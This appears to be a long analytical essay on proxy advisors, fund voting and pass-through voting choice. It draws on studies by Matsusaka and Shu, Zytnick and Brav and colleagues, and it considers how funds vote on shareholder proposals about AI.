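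The averages hide much bigger differences between topics. On proposals about corporate lobbying, ISS advice moved votes in the opposite direction from the one information would have 72 percent of the time. Sustainability was the only common topic on which Glass Lewis did reliably worse than a coin toss. Both topics are closer than director elections to the usual AI proposal, which asks a company to report on a social risk. The study ended before AI proposals became common, but it gives some reason to trust both advisors less on AI than on routine matters.

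### How good a stand-in is "informed"?

Downloading a proxy statement is a weak measure of whether a fund is informed. The fund may not read it, or may download it for one item and ignore the others. It may also get its information elsewhere, such as from a Bloomberg terminal. These errors should mostly make the effect of information look smaller than it is.

A more worrying problem is that the company writes the proxy statement. It includes the sponsor's argument for a shareholder proposal, but also the board's recommendation and a lot about the company in its own words. Funds that had downloaded the statement were 8.7 percent more likely to side with management on shareholder proposals. Matsusaka and Shu think this difference is too small to explain their results, and they found no such difference in votes on management's own proposals or on directors. But AI proposals come from shareholders,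 so some votes on them that look informed may reflect deference to the board.

Funds that do their own research are also larger and hold bigger stakes, and they may vote differently because they want different things. Matsusaka and Shu tested this in several ways. When they compared votes by the same fund company in the same year, information still lowered support on nine of the ten common topics, but by less, so some of the original gap came from the type of fund. They also used circumstances that affect whether a fund downloads a statement but shouldn't change its opinion of a proposal, such as whether the meeting falls in the busy months of April to June. Information still lowered support. Together, the tests are decent evidence that reading the statements changes votes.

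None of this shows whether funds vote as their savers want. Matsusaka and Shu ask whether advice helps funds vote as the funds themselves want, and they use "distortion" for advice that pushes funds away from the votes they would cast if informed, whatever their savers would choose. Such advice could move a fund closer to its savers' preferences. For example, if most savers wanted companies to disclose their lobbying and informed fund managers did not, ISS's advice on lobbying would have improved representation despite its 28 percent distortion score.

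### Did a minority of clients tilt the advice?

Matsusaka and Shu suspect that ISS slanted its advice towards socially responsible investors, who accept somewhat lower returns in exchange for social goals. These funds cast only about 5 percent of the votes in the data, but their customers expect them to vote on social issues, and influencing ISS's recommendations would also win them the votes of its robovoters. Other funds have little reason to object, since they mostly want cheap vote execution and some evidence to show the SEC that they voted responsibly. Similarly, competing advisors in the earlier model tilt towards the clients who care most.

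Some of the evidence fits. Informed socially responsible funds were 18 to 22 percentage points more likely than other informed funds to support the ten common types of proposal. ISS's advice usually moved votes in the direction the socially responsible funds preferred, and Glass Lewis's usually moved them the other way.

But this shows only that ISS and these investors leaned the same way. ISS might have reached its positions independently, for instance because it generally believed shareholders should have more power over boards. Matsusaka and Shu cite anecdotes of activists pressing advisors to change their recommendations, but they do not measure the pressure or show that recommendations changed after it. They call their evidence suggestive, which seems right. It would be much stronger if someone showed that ISS changed its advice after complaints from socially responsible clients but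 not after complaints from equally large groups of other clients.

ISS sells consulting to companies as well as advice to their shareholders, so a more familiar suspicion is that it favours the companies. That conflict would presumably tilt its advice towards management, but ISS's advice raised support for lobbying and sustainability proposals that managements usually oppose. The conflict could still affect its advice in individual cases.

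### The advisors' reply

The advisors say critics misunderstand how investors use them. Glass Lewis (2025) says most of its clients already use a custom or thematic policy. In a separate article, Glass Lewis cites research by the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), a UN-backed investor body. PRI interviewed 25 people in the industry and analysed about 100,000 votes on environmental and social questions and over a million on governance. It concluded that investors do not simply follow recommendations, and that the vast majority of the votes advisors processed were based on tailored policies.

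PRI's evidence is a serious objection to the more alarming claims, but its sample consists of investors who have publicly committed to responsible investment, and they are probably more attentive than average. Matsusaka and Shu found that over 90 percent of the votes by advisors' customers matched the standard recommendation, and they doubt that ISS has the staff to tailor its advice for about 40,000 meetings a year. Their figure isn't decisive either, because director elections made up about 86 percent of the votes, and nearly every policy leads to the same vote on an uncontroversial director. Agreement on the minority of items where the advisor opposes management would be much more revealing.

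The advisors' other defence is that their advice follows investors' opinions. ISS and Glass Lewis survey clients every year, and Shu found that the advisors were more likely to change a recommendation, on a director or on a broad issue such as climate, when many investors had disagreed with it. But this corrects their advice less than it might seem to, because robovoters always appear to agree. PRI itself noted that investors give advisors little feedback, and that only a minority of those who hire outside managers review how those managers voted.

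Advice can also improve votes by alerting shareholders to a dispute. Buechel and colleagues' *When do proxy advisors improve corporate decisions?* models shareholders who know less than the board. If an advisor agrees with the board, the shareholders approve the proposal without further study, but if it disagrees, some of them do their own research. In that model the advisor can be useful even when it is often wrong, provided that enough clients respond to its objections by doing research, which robovoters never do.

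### Political pressure on the advisors

American regulators have recently put much more pressure on the advisors. In December 2025 President Trump signed *Executive Order 14366* (2025), which accuses ISS and Glass Lewis of advancing "radical politically-motivated agendas". It directs the SEC to consider new disclosure rules and assess whether advisors should register as investment advisers, the Federal Trade Commission to investigate unfair practices, and the Labor Department to revise its rules on who owes duties to pension savers. The order mostly directs agencies to review and consider changes, so its effect depends on what they do.

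The order also assumes an answer to what investors want, declaring that "investor returns should be the only priority". It directs the SEC to examine whether advisers breach their duties when they follow recommendations on non-financial factors. Under that rule, savers who would give up a little return for stronger human rights safeguards on AI would lose representation, while savers who care only about returns would gain some if Matsusaka and Shu are right about ISS.

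In August 2026 the Justice Department withdrew a 1987 letter saying it did not intend to bring an antitrust case against ISS, then a new firm. The department said the letter did not cover the consulting ISS now sells to companies, and that two firms with over 90 percent of the market raise serious competition concerns. It added that proxy advising is "not inherently problematic". *DOJ Withdraws 1987 ISS Business Review Letter* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the withdrawal is neither an enforcement action nor a finding that ISS broke the law. Florida's attorney general had already brought an antitrust suit in November 2025, and at least thirteen states have proposed or passed laws on proxy advisors, according to Jones Day's *DOJ Withdraws Antitrust Guidance for Proxy Advisory Industry* (2026).

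Proxy advisors have challenged state and federal actions in court. A federal judge blocked a Kansas law that put extra burdens on recommendations against management (Law360, *Kan. Proxy Adviser Law Blocked For Viewpoint Discrimination*). Such a law would push advice towards the board's position regardless of what investors wanted. In September 2026, ISS challenged an SEC subpoena for millions of lines of data on how its clients voted (ISS STOXX, *ISS Challenges Unconstitutional SEC Request for Client Voting Information*, 2026).

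Breaking up the proxy advice market might not help. The theory paper *Proxy Advisory Firms* finds that reducing advisors' market power can have negative effects. One plausible reason is that cheaper advice leads more shareholders to skip their own research.

### Menus and in-house AI

Glass Lewis announced in October 2025 that it would stop giving a single benchmark recommendation. It said that AI makes tailored voting cheaper and that its clients increasingly differ, particularly in Europe and the United States. A spokesperson also told Reuters that the change resulted indirectly from Republican criticism, according to Mayer Brown's *Glass Lewis Announces End to Benchmark Recommendations* (2025). Clients will instead choose among four perspectives. One, Global Stewardship, combines core governance standards with attention to sustainability risks that affect a company's finances. Another,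 Sustainability Focused, gives more weight to risks that could become financially important over longer periods. Glass Lewis now plans to launch the perspectives in September 2027 and will keep the benchmark for that year's main voting season, according to Goodwin's *Glass Lewis Announces Multi-Perspective Framework* (2026).

Four recommendations should fit a varied set of clients better than one. Meridian's *Glass Lewis Ending Benchmark Vote Recommendations Next Fall* (2026) expects little change in director and pay votes, because clients already vote through custom policies, but says the four recommendations may differ significantly on environmental and social questions. Most AI proposals would be in that category, so a fund's choice among the four could largely settle its AI votes. The fund could still vote automatically with whichever it picked, and it would be choosing for all its savers.

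Some managers are dropping the advisors altogether. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management arm told clients that it would use an in-house AI tool, Proxy IQ, to analyse data from more than 3,000 American company meetings, Banking Dive reported. The tool gives recommendations to portfolio managers, as the advisors used to, according to Capital Brief's *JP Morgan severs ties with all proxy advisors*. American Banker's *JPMorgan drops proxy advisory firms in favor of AI platform* reports that JPMorgan had already barred its staff from using the advisors' research and recommendations, so the change is smaller than it sounds.

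Wells Fargo's wealth management arm left ISS the same month for an internal platform that runs on technology from Broadridge, a company that handles much of the paperwork for shareholder voting. Romanek notes in *Second Institutional Investor Stops Using Proxy Advisors* that the switch does not cover the Wells Fargo mutual funds, for which another firm votes.

Managers who still use proxy advisors also have less reason to rely on them. Funds bought advice partly because they believed the SEC expected them to vote, and *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (Almazora, 2026) reports new guidance that loosens this expectation for index funds.

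In-house AI could reduce distortion by making research cheap enough for a manager to study every proposal under its own policy. It would also remove any tilt that comes from an advisor's other clients, but the manager's own conflicts of interest would remain. Matsusaka and Shu cite earlier work suggesting that business ties with a company, such as managing its pension plan, affect funds' votes on shareholder proposals but not on management's, and nearly all AI proposals come from shareholders. Clients of ISS and Glass Lewis can compare the two firms' published policies and notice when the firms disagree, as they did over Microsoft. Outsiders can't make a similar comparison with an in-house tool unless the manager publishes its recommendations. Funds must still disclose their votes, so researchers could use Matsusaka and Shu's method to check whether JPMorgan's votes moved closer to those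 of informed funds after it adopted Proxy IQ.

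## Do funds vote as their investors would, including on AI?

Even a manager who studied every proposal could vote against savers' wishes, because managers mostly assume that savers want returns, and savers may want other things too. Hart and Zingales (2017) argue in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* that this assumption is too narrow.

### Returns or welfare

Hart and Zingales start from Milton Friedman's claim that a company's managers work for its shareholders and should do what the shareholders want. Friedman thought this generally meant making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. But the people who ultimately own shares also buy electric cars and free-range chicken, sometimes paying more to do so. If someone would spend $100 of their own money to prevent $120 of pollution, they would presumably want a company they partly own to do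 the same.

Friedman's followers can reply that companies should earn the money and let shareholders do good with it. That works for charity, because a shareholder can donate as easily as the company can, but it fails when making the profit causes harm that is hard to undo. Hart and Zingales give the example of Walmart selling high-capacity magazines of the sort used in mass killings. Spending the profits on gun control may do less good than not selling the magazines. Similarly, a shareholder who objects to how an army uses Microsoft's cloud services can't reverse that use by donating a dividend.

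Suppose that, in their model, a company can work in a dirty way that earns $100 million and does $40 million of damage to outsiders, or in a clean way that earns $90 million and does none. Each shareholder gives the damage a weight λ between 0 (ignore it) and 1 (count it like their own money). A shareholder votes for the clean way if 90 is greater than 100 − 40λ, which means λ is above 0.25. In general, λ has to exceed the profit lost divided by the damage avoided. If the median shareholder's λ is 0.3, the clean way wins the vote, although it makes the company worth $10 million less. If the company instead gave up $10 million to prevent exactly $10 million of damage, λ would have to exceed 1, so nobody would vote for it, and Friedman is right about that case.

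A board or fund manager can't learn the median λ from the accounts. Hart and Zingales suggest polling investors, which is cheap online, or creating index funds that promise to vote a certain way on one issue, such as sales of assault weapons. They also assume that people feel responsible for a company's harm only when they have a say in it. If so, a saver could happily hold oil shares and still vote against drilling, so buying a fund is weak evidence of how someone would vote.

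The usual reply is that funds owe their investors returns. ERISA, the American law on private pensions, requires those who run a plan to act solely in its members' interest and for the exclusive purpose of providing benefits, which people generally interpret in financial terms. There are good reasons for a strict rule. "Welfare" is hard to measure, so managers could use it to justify pursuing their own politics. Members of a compulsory pension plan also can't leave if the majority votes to accept smaller pensions.

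Hart and Zingales say that without a vote, managers of compulsory plans will either ignore everything except money or guess what members want and risk imposing their own views. But a vote doesn't fully solve the problem, because outvoted members still bear the cost. This objection seems weakest for proposals that ask a company like Microsoft to publish a report, which costs little compared with the company's profits. It is stronger for proposals that would make the company turn away customers.

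Hart and Zingales (2022), in *The New Corporate Governance*, note that shareholders increasingly press companies to do things that may lower their market value. This is hard to explain if shareholders care only about market value.

### How individuals vote their own shares

For a long time nobody could compare how American funds and individuals voted, because only the funds publish their votes. *Do Mutual Funds Represent Individual Investors?* (Zytnick 2022) is the main comparison. It uses anonymised data for 2015 to 2017 from Broadridge, which has records of individuals' votes because it handles voting for nearly all American brokers. The data include about 80 million accounts that held mutual funds. About 17 percent of them also held shares directly, so Zytnick could compare how a person voted their own shares with how their funds voted.

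The table shows the percentage of votes in favour, counting every vote equally.

| Type of proposal | Mutual funds | Individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholder proposals on social and environmental issues | 24.3% | 24.8% |
| Shareholder proposals on corporate governance | 47.1% | 26.8% |
| Management proposals | 94.4% | 92.4% |

On average, funds and individuals show almost identical support for social and environmental proposals, the category that usually covers AI proposals. Both averages are far below the 65 percent of these proposals that ISS supported, and much closer to Glass Lewis's 33 percent. The large gap is on governance, where funds are much more likely than individuals to vote for limits on the board's power.

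However, individuals with different amounts of money vote differently. In a study of the same investors' direct holdings, Brav and colleagues found that people with small stakes supported social and environmental proposals more often than institutions did, while people with large stakes supported them less. Individuals were also much less sensitive to proxy advice. When ISS opposed management, support for management was 50.7 percentage points lower among institutions but only 1.8 points lower among individuals. Most individuals don't see ISS's advice, so the 1.8 points probably reflect facts that both ISS and individuals noticed.

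Even among people who hold shares directly, the default affects who votes. Companies can mail shareholders who haven't chosen a delivery method either a full package with a paper ballot or a one-page notice that directs them to a website. When companies switched from the package to the notice, turnout among these shareholders fell from roughly 9 percent to 6 percent. People who had previously voted online didn't change their behaviour, so the missing paper ballot apparently caused the drop.

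### Equal averages can hide disagreement

A fund can support the same percentage of proposals as its investors and still disagree with them about which ones to support. Individuals tend to vote the same way on every social or environmental proposal. In Zytnick's data, the voter's identity explains about 65 percent of the variation in individuals' votes, and the proposal explains only 3 percent. For funds, the figures are 42 and 22 percent, because funds support some proposals and oppose others, largely in line with proxy advice.

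A fund can nearly match individuals' average support for proposals and still disagree with them more often than a fund that always votes no. Suppose, as a simplification, that 24.8 percent of individuals support each proposal. A fund that always votes no disagrees with 24.8 percent of individual votes. A fund that supports 24.3 percent of the proposals disagrees with 75.2 percent of individual votes when it votes yes and 24.8 percent when it votes no, for an average of 37 percent.

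Vanguard's votes against all 241 social and environmental proposals in 2025 may have been more faithful to its investors than they appear. Only 1.4 percent of the proposals in Zytnick's data won a majority of individuals' votes, so a fund that always voted no would rarely have opposed the majority. But the data count only the votes of the minority of individual shareholders who vote, and infrequent voters supported these proposals more than frequent voters did. The data are also about a decade old and don't show that a typical Vanguard saver would vote like a typical direct shareholder.

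### Do savers pick funds that vote like them?

If savers chose funds partly for their votes, funds whose investors favored social and environmental proposals would support more of them. Zytnick tested this on 800 funds, each with at least 15 investors who had themselves voted on ten or more such proposals. If one fund's investors were 10 percentage points more supportive than another's, the fund itself was about 9 points more supportive. This match between funds and investors came entirely from funds with an explicit environmental or social mission, known as ESG funds. After allowing for these, the 9 points fell to 0.06.

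The 0.06 estimate is imprecise because, apart from ESG funds, nearly every fund has investors who support about 30 percent of proposals on average, which leaves little variation to learn from. The margin of error allows values from about −4 to +4 points. The result still rules out the close match that the first calculation suggested, and the abstract of Zytnick's 2024 revision states the same conclusion.

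Index funds' votes seem to match their investors' views especially poorly. These funds supported social and environmental proposals about 12 percentage points less often than other funds, although their investors were more supportive than other funds' investors. Many savers own Microsoft and Netflix through index funds.

Zytnick can see the preferences only of people who vote, and checked in two ways whether this affected the results. The first check used companies' choice between paper ballots and notices, which changes who votes but apparently not how they vote. Correcting for turnout this way lowered individuals' average support for management from 88 percent to between 86 and 87 percent, but the check combined all types of proposal. The second check replaced people's votes with their neighbourhood's vote in the 2016 presidential election, which is also available for non-voters. It showed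 the same pattern, with some sorting into ESG funds and little elsewhere, though neighbourhood politics is a crude guide to one person's views.

The simplest explanation is that savers don't know how their funds vote. The SEC has required funds to publish their votes since 2003 so that investors could monitor the funds, but one mid-sized institution's form runs to 423 pages. Savers responded to obvious signals, such as a fund calling itself sustainable, but not to Morningstar's sustainability ratings. Funds' votes also matched investors' views better when Zytnick weighted investors by how much of the fund they owned. Wealthier savers may look more closely at how funds vote, or funds may be more attentive to them.

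Some investors may be content with a fund that votes differently from how they would. They may enjoy voting for a social proposal with their own few shares but not want a large fund to help it pass. Others may trust a manager to know better, or like a fund that opposes such proposals because they take this as a sign that it is serious about returns. Zytnick's data can't distinguish these investors from inattentive ones. The best way to find out is to ask investors what they want their fund to do.

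### A pension fund that asked

In 2018, Pensioenfonds Detailhandel, a Dutch pension fund for retail workers, gave members a vote on its sustainable investment policy and worked with researchers who surveyed them. Bauer, Ruof and colleagues (2021) report in *Get Real! Individuals Prefer More Sustainable Investments* that two-thirds of participants wanted the fund to press companies on more of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, even when they expected this to hurt returns. According to the asset manager Mirova's summary of the paper, 67.9 percent voted for expanding the policy from three goals to four and 10.8 percent voted against.

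The board of the €20.8 billion fund had committed beforehand to carry out the result of the vote, which matters because it is easy to support sustainability in a survey that changes nothing. Support stayed strong in a later survey, after the fund had carried out the choice. According to *Get Real! Your Pension Fund Participants Want to Invest More Sustainably*, the fund's own summary by Upperman, Groot and colleagues, members who voted yes were not motivated by expected higher returns, and they were not confused or short of information.

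The two surveys had 1,669 and 3,186 respondents, a small share of the members of a fund that serves a whole sector. With 1,669 respondents, the sampling error is only about two points, but people who care about sustainability may have been more likely to answer. If one in ten members answered and 68 percent of them said yes, but only 45 percent of the rest would have, true support would be 47 percent. The result is good evidence that many members would accept some financial risk for social goals, but weaker evidence that two-thirds would.

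Two-thirds of Dutch members said yes, while only a quarter of American individuals' votes supported social proposals. The countries and the people differ, but so do the questions. The Dutch fund asked about a general direction, while American shareholders vote on a specific request to a specific company, on a ballot that nearly always shows management's recommendation to vote against it. A fund asking savers for their views on AI could probably get quite different answers depending on which kind of question it used.

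Adding a fourth goal is also a small change. Smeets, Bauer and colleagues (2025) have registered an experiment with higher stakes. Members of a Dutch pension fund get a binding vote that could bring a fivefold increase in the fund's impact investments, which are meant to do measurable good. According to the registration, this may lower the fund's returns.

### What shareholders have asked companies about AI

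No comparable study exists for AI, but shareholders have voted on AI proposals often enough to allow a rough comparison. In 2024 the American union federation AFL-CIO submitted a proposal asking Apple and Netflix to report on their use of AI in their business and disclose any ethical guidelines they had adopted. Apple tried to keep the proposal off its ballot, but SEC staff refused. The proposal won about 37.5 percent of the votes at Apple in February and about 43.3 percent at Netflix in June, much more than most social proposals get.

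Later proposals have asked for more than general disclosure. The December 2025 proposal at Microsoft, on misuse by customers, won only 26 percent support. Support may have been lower because the question was more pointed, because ISS and Glass Lewis were split, or because investors' mood had changed since 2024, but one vote can't show which of these mattered.

BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street backed almost none of the AI resolutions that Stewart and Meng examined, and their votes could defeat a resolution that had a majority among other shareholders. If the three managers cast a fifth of the votes at Netflix, all against, then the 43.3 percent in favour came from the other 80 percent of votes, and about 54 percent of other shareholders' votes were in favour. The same assumption gives 47 percent at Apple. The one-fifth share is a guess, and BlackRock's one vote in favour might have been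 at either company.

Surveys suggest that the public is more worried about AI than these managers' votes imply. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and about a tenth were more excited than concerned. These figures don't show that the funds are ignoring their savers.

One reason is that Pew surveyed adults in general, including many who own no shares. A person can also be very worried about AI and still think that a report from Netflix is useless, or that regulation is the government's job. Survey questions don't mention what a proposal would cost or why the board opposes it, while ballots include at least the board's argument. Individuals who vote their own shares reject most social proposals, though many of them presumably tell pollsters that they care about the environment. Votes from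 2015 to 2017 on climate or lobbying also don't show how savers would vote on AI, which worries people for different reasons.

Broadridge's records could answer much of this by showing how direct owners of Microsoft shares voted on the 2025 proposal, by size of holding, and whether those who also own index funds voted differently from their funds. Only a survey could measure the views of people who don't vote.

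*Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) reports Broadridge figures showing that 47 percent fewer environmental and social proposals reached a vote in 2026 than in 2025. Average support for all shareholder proposals rose from 24.3 to 27.9 percent, with gains among both individuals and institutions. Investors may have warmed to such proposals, or the average may have risen because less popular proposals disappeared. If nine proposals average 30 percent support and a tenth would get 10 percent, leaving out the tenth raises the average from 28 to 30 percent without anyone changing their mind. Proposals can disappear for reasons unrelated to what investors think of them, as when Amazon excluded seven from its 2026 ballot.

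### Taking the question off the ballot

The proposals at Apple, Netflix and Microsoft came to a vote through Rule 14a-8, the federal rule that requires a company to include qualifying shareholder proposals in its proxy statement. Someone who has held $2,000 of shares for three years can use it to put a proposal to all shareholders. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), published in September, would abolish the rule and leave the inclusion of proposals to state law and companies' governing documents. The SEC argues that the rule exceeds the agency's legal authority and gives policy reasons for ending it.

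Shareholders could still raise a proposal at the meeting itself, or pay to send their own proxy materials to other shareholders. Few small shareholders could afford to contact every owner of Microsoft, so in practice companies would have much more control over which questions about AI came to a vote. Hart and Zingales recommended roughly the opposite. They thought funds promising to vote a certain way on moral questions hadn't appeared because the rules already made it hard to get such questions onto the ballot.

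The SEC would also change Rule 14a-4, which covers proposals that come up at a meeting but aren't in the company's proxy materials. Companies could decide how to vote the shares of shareholders who had sent in a proxy on more of these proposals, unless the shareholder ticked a box to opt out. This default would favour the board. If 1,000 shareholders returned proxies and 50 ticked the box, the company could vote the shares of the other 950 against an AI proposal that many of them had never seen. The alternatives the SEC considered include reversing the default and giving shareholders a separate box for each proposal.

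The changes are not final. The SEC gave the public 60 days to comment, and *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (Webb and Gambetta, 2026) reports that experts think a lawsuit could pause the repeal. It also reports fears of a "race to bottom", in which states compete for companies by giving shareholders fewer rights. If the repeal goes through, even a fund that always voted according to its savers' views on AI could have very few chances to do so.

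## What happens when fund investors can choose how their shares are voted?

The largest index fund managers now offer many savers a say on the questions that do reach a ballot. In *The Proxy Voting Choice Revolution*, Brav and colleagues trace the spread of pass-through voting, which the managers call voting choice, to political pressure. After the managers started backing more environmental and social proposals, several Republican-led states passed laws in response. In 2022 a group of senators proposed the INDEX Act, which would have required managers of index funds to vote as their investors instructed. BlackRock opened its programme to institutions that year, and Vanguard and State Street opened theirs to individual savers in 2023. A manager who offers choice mainly to satisfy politicians has little incentive to check whether the options suit the people who pick them.

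### Splitting the ballot

The fund still owns the shares, but it splits its votes according to its investors' instructions. If an index fund holds a million Microsoft shares and an investor owns one ten-thousandth of the fund, the fund votes 100 of those shares as that investor instructs.

Hardly anyone would vote separately at hundreds of companies a year, so fund managers offer a menu of ready-made policies. Each saver picks one, and the firm behind it, usually a proxy advisor, decides each vote. If savers with 18 percent of the fund pick a policy that calls for supporting a proposal, and everyone else's policy calls for opposing it, the fund votes 180,000 of its million shares for the proposal and 820,000 against.

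All three programmes are opt-in, and the default is the manager's own policy. Vanguard (2026) says that one selection covers every participating fund in the account and extends automatically to funds that join later. A saver therefore can't pick one policy for a sustainable fund and another for the rest. A choice made this year will also apply to future votes on AI questions that nobody has raised yet.

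| Manager | Index assets whose investors can choose | Policies on the menu |
|---|---|---|
| BlackRock | $3.96 trillion (June 2026) | BlackRock's own, plus 16 outside policies for institutions or 7 for individuals |
| State Street | $1.9 trillion (January 2026) | State Street's own, one that follows the company's board, and 10 outside policies |
| Vanguard | Nearly $4 trillion (end of 2025) | 5, including Vanguard's own |

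Other managers are also adopting pass-through voting. Almazora reports that more than 900 funds offered it in the year to June 2026, up from roughly 400 a year earlier.

### Who takes part

BlackRock reports that clients with $923 billion, or 23 percent of the eligible money, were using its programme in June 2026. At Vanguard, 507,000 savers with $151.3 billion were taking part at the end of July, about 2 percent of the 22 million eligible investors and 4 percent of the eligible money.

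Most of BlackRock's clients are institutions, while most of Vanguard's are individuals. A pension fund with its own staff and views on voting has much more reason to choose than someone with a retirement account. BlackRock also lists relying on its own stewardship team as one of clients' four options, so its total may include some clients who chose the votes they would have had anyway.

The share of eligible money in Vanguard's programme rose only from about 3.4 to 3.8 percent in a year. The total grew much more, from $9 billion held by 82,000 participants to $151.3 billion, largely because Vanguard opened the programme to many more funds. Vanguard's *Investor Choice* (2025) said participation was on track to pass 10 percent, but that figure covered only clients who hold their funds in a Vanguard brokerage account.

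Over the same year, the average participant's holding rose from about $110,000 to $298,000. Some newcomers may be wealthier savers, and some are probably institutions or retirement plans.

Savers in a retirement plan may not get to choose how their shares are voted. Vanguard lets an employer that runs a 401(k), the usual American workplace pension account, pick a voting policy for its employees or let them choose. Employers whose plans cover more than 100,000 people joined the program in 2025. A financial adviser's head office can also choose for the adviser's clients.

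An employer has its own reasons to prefer some policies. Its executives answer to a board, and may like a policy that supports boards. The employer may also fear being sued. In *Spence v. American Airlines*, a Texas court held that the managers of the airline's retirement plan had breached their duty of loyalty by not challenging BlackRock's environmental and social activism. After that ruling, a policy with "wealth" or "board" in its name probably looks safer to employers than one with "ESG".

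Brav and colleagues suggest, in what they call a cynical reading, that employers' choices could explain why so much money follows company boards. By July 2026 the board-aligned policy had 38 percent of the participating money at Vanguard, ahead of Vanguard's own policy at 28 percent. A year earlier Vanguard's policy led. The change is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because wealthy individuals may also trust boards.

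### Eight Vanguard funds

Brav and colleagues studied eight Vanguard funds in the year to June 2025. They combined Vanguard's record of how it cast votes under each policy with the funds' filings, which give the number of shares behind each vote.

The researchers had to infer how many savers took part because the filings don't separate those who picked Vanguard's policy from those who did nothing. Vanguard's policy governed 98.16 percent of the money, leaving 1.84 percent under others. Vanguard had disclosed that participants put about 35 percent of their money under its policy, so the 1.84 percent must be the other 65 percent of participating money. Dividing 1.84 by 0.65 gives a participation rate of 2.8 percent. The rate ranged from 1.1 percent in one fund to 5.1 percent in another.

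The table shows what participants chose and how often votes under each policy differed from Vanguard's own.

| Policy | Share of participating money | All votes | Auditors | Executive pay | Social proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard's own | 35% | – | – | – | – |
| Company board-aligned | 24% | 1.1% | 0% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Egan-Jones Wealth-Focused | 23% | 4.7% | 0.3% | 25.7% | 1.0% |
| Glass Lewis ESG | 18% | 28.3% | 43.9% | 49.4% | 48.0% |
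| Mirror voting | 0.5% | – | – | – | – |

Vanguard took the fact that no policy attracted more than 35 percent of investors as a sign of diverse views. But on social proposals, including most AI ones, the five policies offer much less choice than their number suggests. Three of them, which together cover 82 percent of the participating money, almost always produced the same votes. The Glass Lewis ESG policy is the only option for a saver who wants to support any AI proposals, and even under that policy about half the votes on social proposals matched Vanguard's.

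### What the labels leave out

Someone who picks a policy called "ESG" probably has climate change or workers' rights in mind. But environmental and social questions made up less than 2 percent of the voting issues in 2024, and choosing the policy also lets Glass Lewis decide how to vote on the rest.

Auditors are the oddest case. Companies ask shareholders each year to approve the firm that checks their accounts, and shareholders nearly always do. Under the ESG policy, Glass Lewis opposes any auditor that a company has kept for 20 years or more. This rule alone produced most of the disagreement with Vanguard on auditors, and in one fund the two disagreed on 74 percent of auditor votes. There are decent arguments for changing auditors, and some European rules require it, but few savers would guess that a sustainability policy includes this rule, which appears deep in the guidelines.

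Reading the guidelines closely wouldn't have been enough either. Brav and colleagues found 1,014 votes on directors where the ESG policy differed from Glass Lewis's ordinary benchmark. They matched 664 of these to a rule in the published ESG policy, such as voting against directors of companies with no climate target, but found no stated reason for the other 350. Glass Lewis may have had good grounds for those votes, since it allows itself discretion to consider a company's circumstances. But the saver couldn't have predicted them or easily learned the reasons for them.

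The name of the Egan-Jones policy, "Wealth-Focused," is less misleading, though it could suggest more deference to management than the policy shows. Its votes on environmental and social proposals do match the board's recommendations almost exactly, but on executive pay Egan-Jones opposed about a quarter of companies, relying on a scoring model that it does not publish.

The researchers tested whether those votes were arbitrary. They estimated what each chief executive would normally earn, given the company's size, performance and industry, and treated the rest as excess pay. An increase of $6.9 million in excess pay was associated with a 6.2-percentage-point higher chance of a vote against. So the model responds to something a wealth-focused investor might well care about, even if the investor can't inspect it.

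Advisors have little commercial incentive to write better policies. Managers typically pay a flat annual fee for several policies, so an advisor earns the same however many savers choose a particular one. Paying by uptake would reward advisors for attracting savers, but it would also reward good marketing, and the label "wealth-focused" is arguably already an example of that.

Menus also have to be short, because savers faced with many long documents tend to give up. The more people's views vary, the more a short menu loses. Brav and colleagues cite Jackson and Zytnick, who found that a voter's general attitude to management accounts for 56 percent of the variation in how individuals vote their own shares, and a second factor accounts for 14.4 percent. Brav and colleagues conclude that views are mostly idiosyncratic. That seems too strong when two factors account for about 70 percent of the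 variation, but the other 30 percent is still a lot for a handful of policies to miss, and it could easily include views on AI.

One improvement would be to let savers use an outside policy for social proposals only and leave votes on auditors and directors to the manager. Savers would have less to read, and the manager would keep most of its votes.

Other proposals drop the menu. The law professors Jill Fisch and Jeff Schwartz would have managers survey savers about their views and vote accordingly. Caleb Griffin, another law professor, would let savers hand their votes to any organisation they trust, such as the environmental campaigners As You Sow or the anti-ESG fund manager Strive. A saver could learn more from a familiar name than from fifty pages of voting guidelines.

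Brav and colleagues doubt both ideas. They argue that a survey short enough for people to finish leaves most hard cases to someone's judgment, and that an open market could favour billionaires and online celebrities. Their worry about celebrities may be fair, but a survey would at least begin with what savers think. It could include a question about AI, while savers choosing from a menu have to guess how an advisor will treat the subject.

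### Would more choice change results?

To see what would happen if the programme grew, Brav and colleagues examined the 132 votes in the 2025 season where support was between 40 and 60 percent. They assumed that all of Vanguard's savers took part and chose policies in the same proportions as the participants in the eight funds. Under those assumptions, 14 of the 132 results would change.

One of the 14 was a vote on executive pay at CoStar, a company that sells property data. Shareholders cast 202.8 million votes for the pay plan and 174.3 million against, which is 53.8 percent in favour. Vanguard's funds held 66.5 million of the shares and voted most of them in favour. Under both the Egan-Jones and the Glass Lewis ESG policies the vote was no, and those two policies had 23 and 18 percent of the participating money. If 41 percent of Vanguard's shares had switched, about 27.3 million votes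 would have moved from yes to no. Support would have fallen to 175.5 million out of 377.1 million, or 46.5 percent, and the plan would have lost. (The paper's text gets 44.4 percent by giving Egan-Jones 35 percent, but 46.5 is the figure in its tables.)

This result depends heavily on the assumption of full participation. Vanguard plans to offer the choice in all its American index funds within a few years, but that doesn't mean everyone will use it. At CoStar, 21 percent of Vanguard's shares would have had to switch for the plan to lose. If 41 percent of participants switch, 52 percent of the money would have to take part, more than thirteen times the present rate. The same calculation for all 14 votes, using the published percentages, gives the following results.

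| Share of Vanguard's money taking part | Results that flip, out of 132 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 |
| 30% | 5 |
| 50% | 6 |
| 100% | 14 |

The other assumption, that newcomers would choose as the early participants did, is also doubtful. Brav and colleagues expect people who opt in to have stronger views than the typical saver. If newcomers were half as likely as early participants to abandon Vanguard's position at CoStar, about 20.5 percent of the shares would switch and the pay plan would still pass with 50.2 percent.

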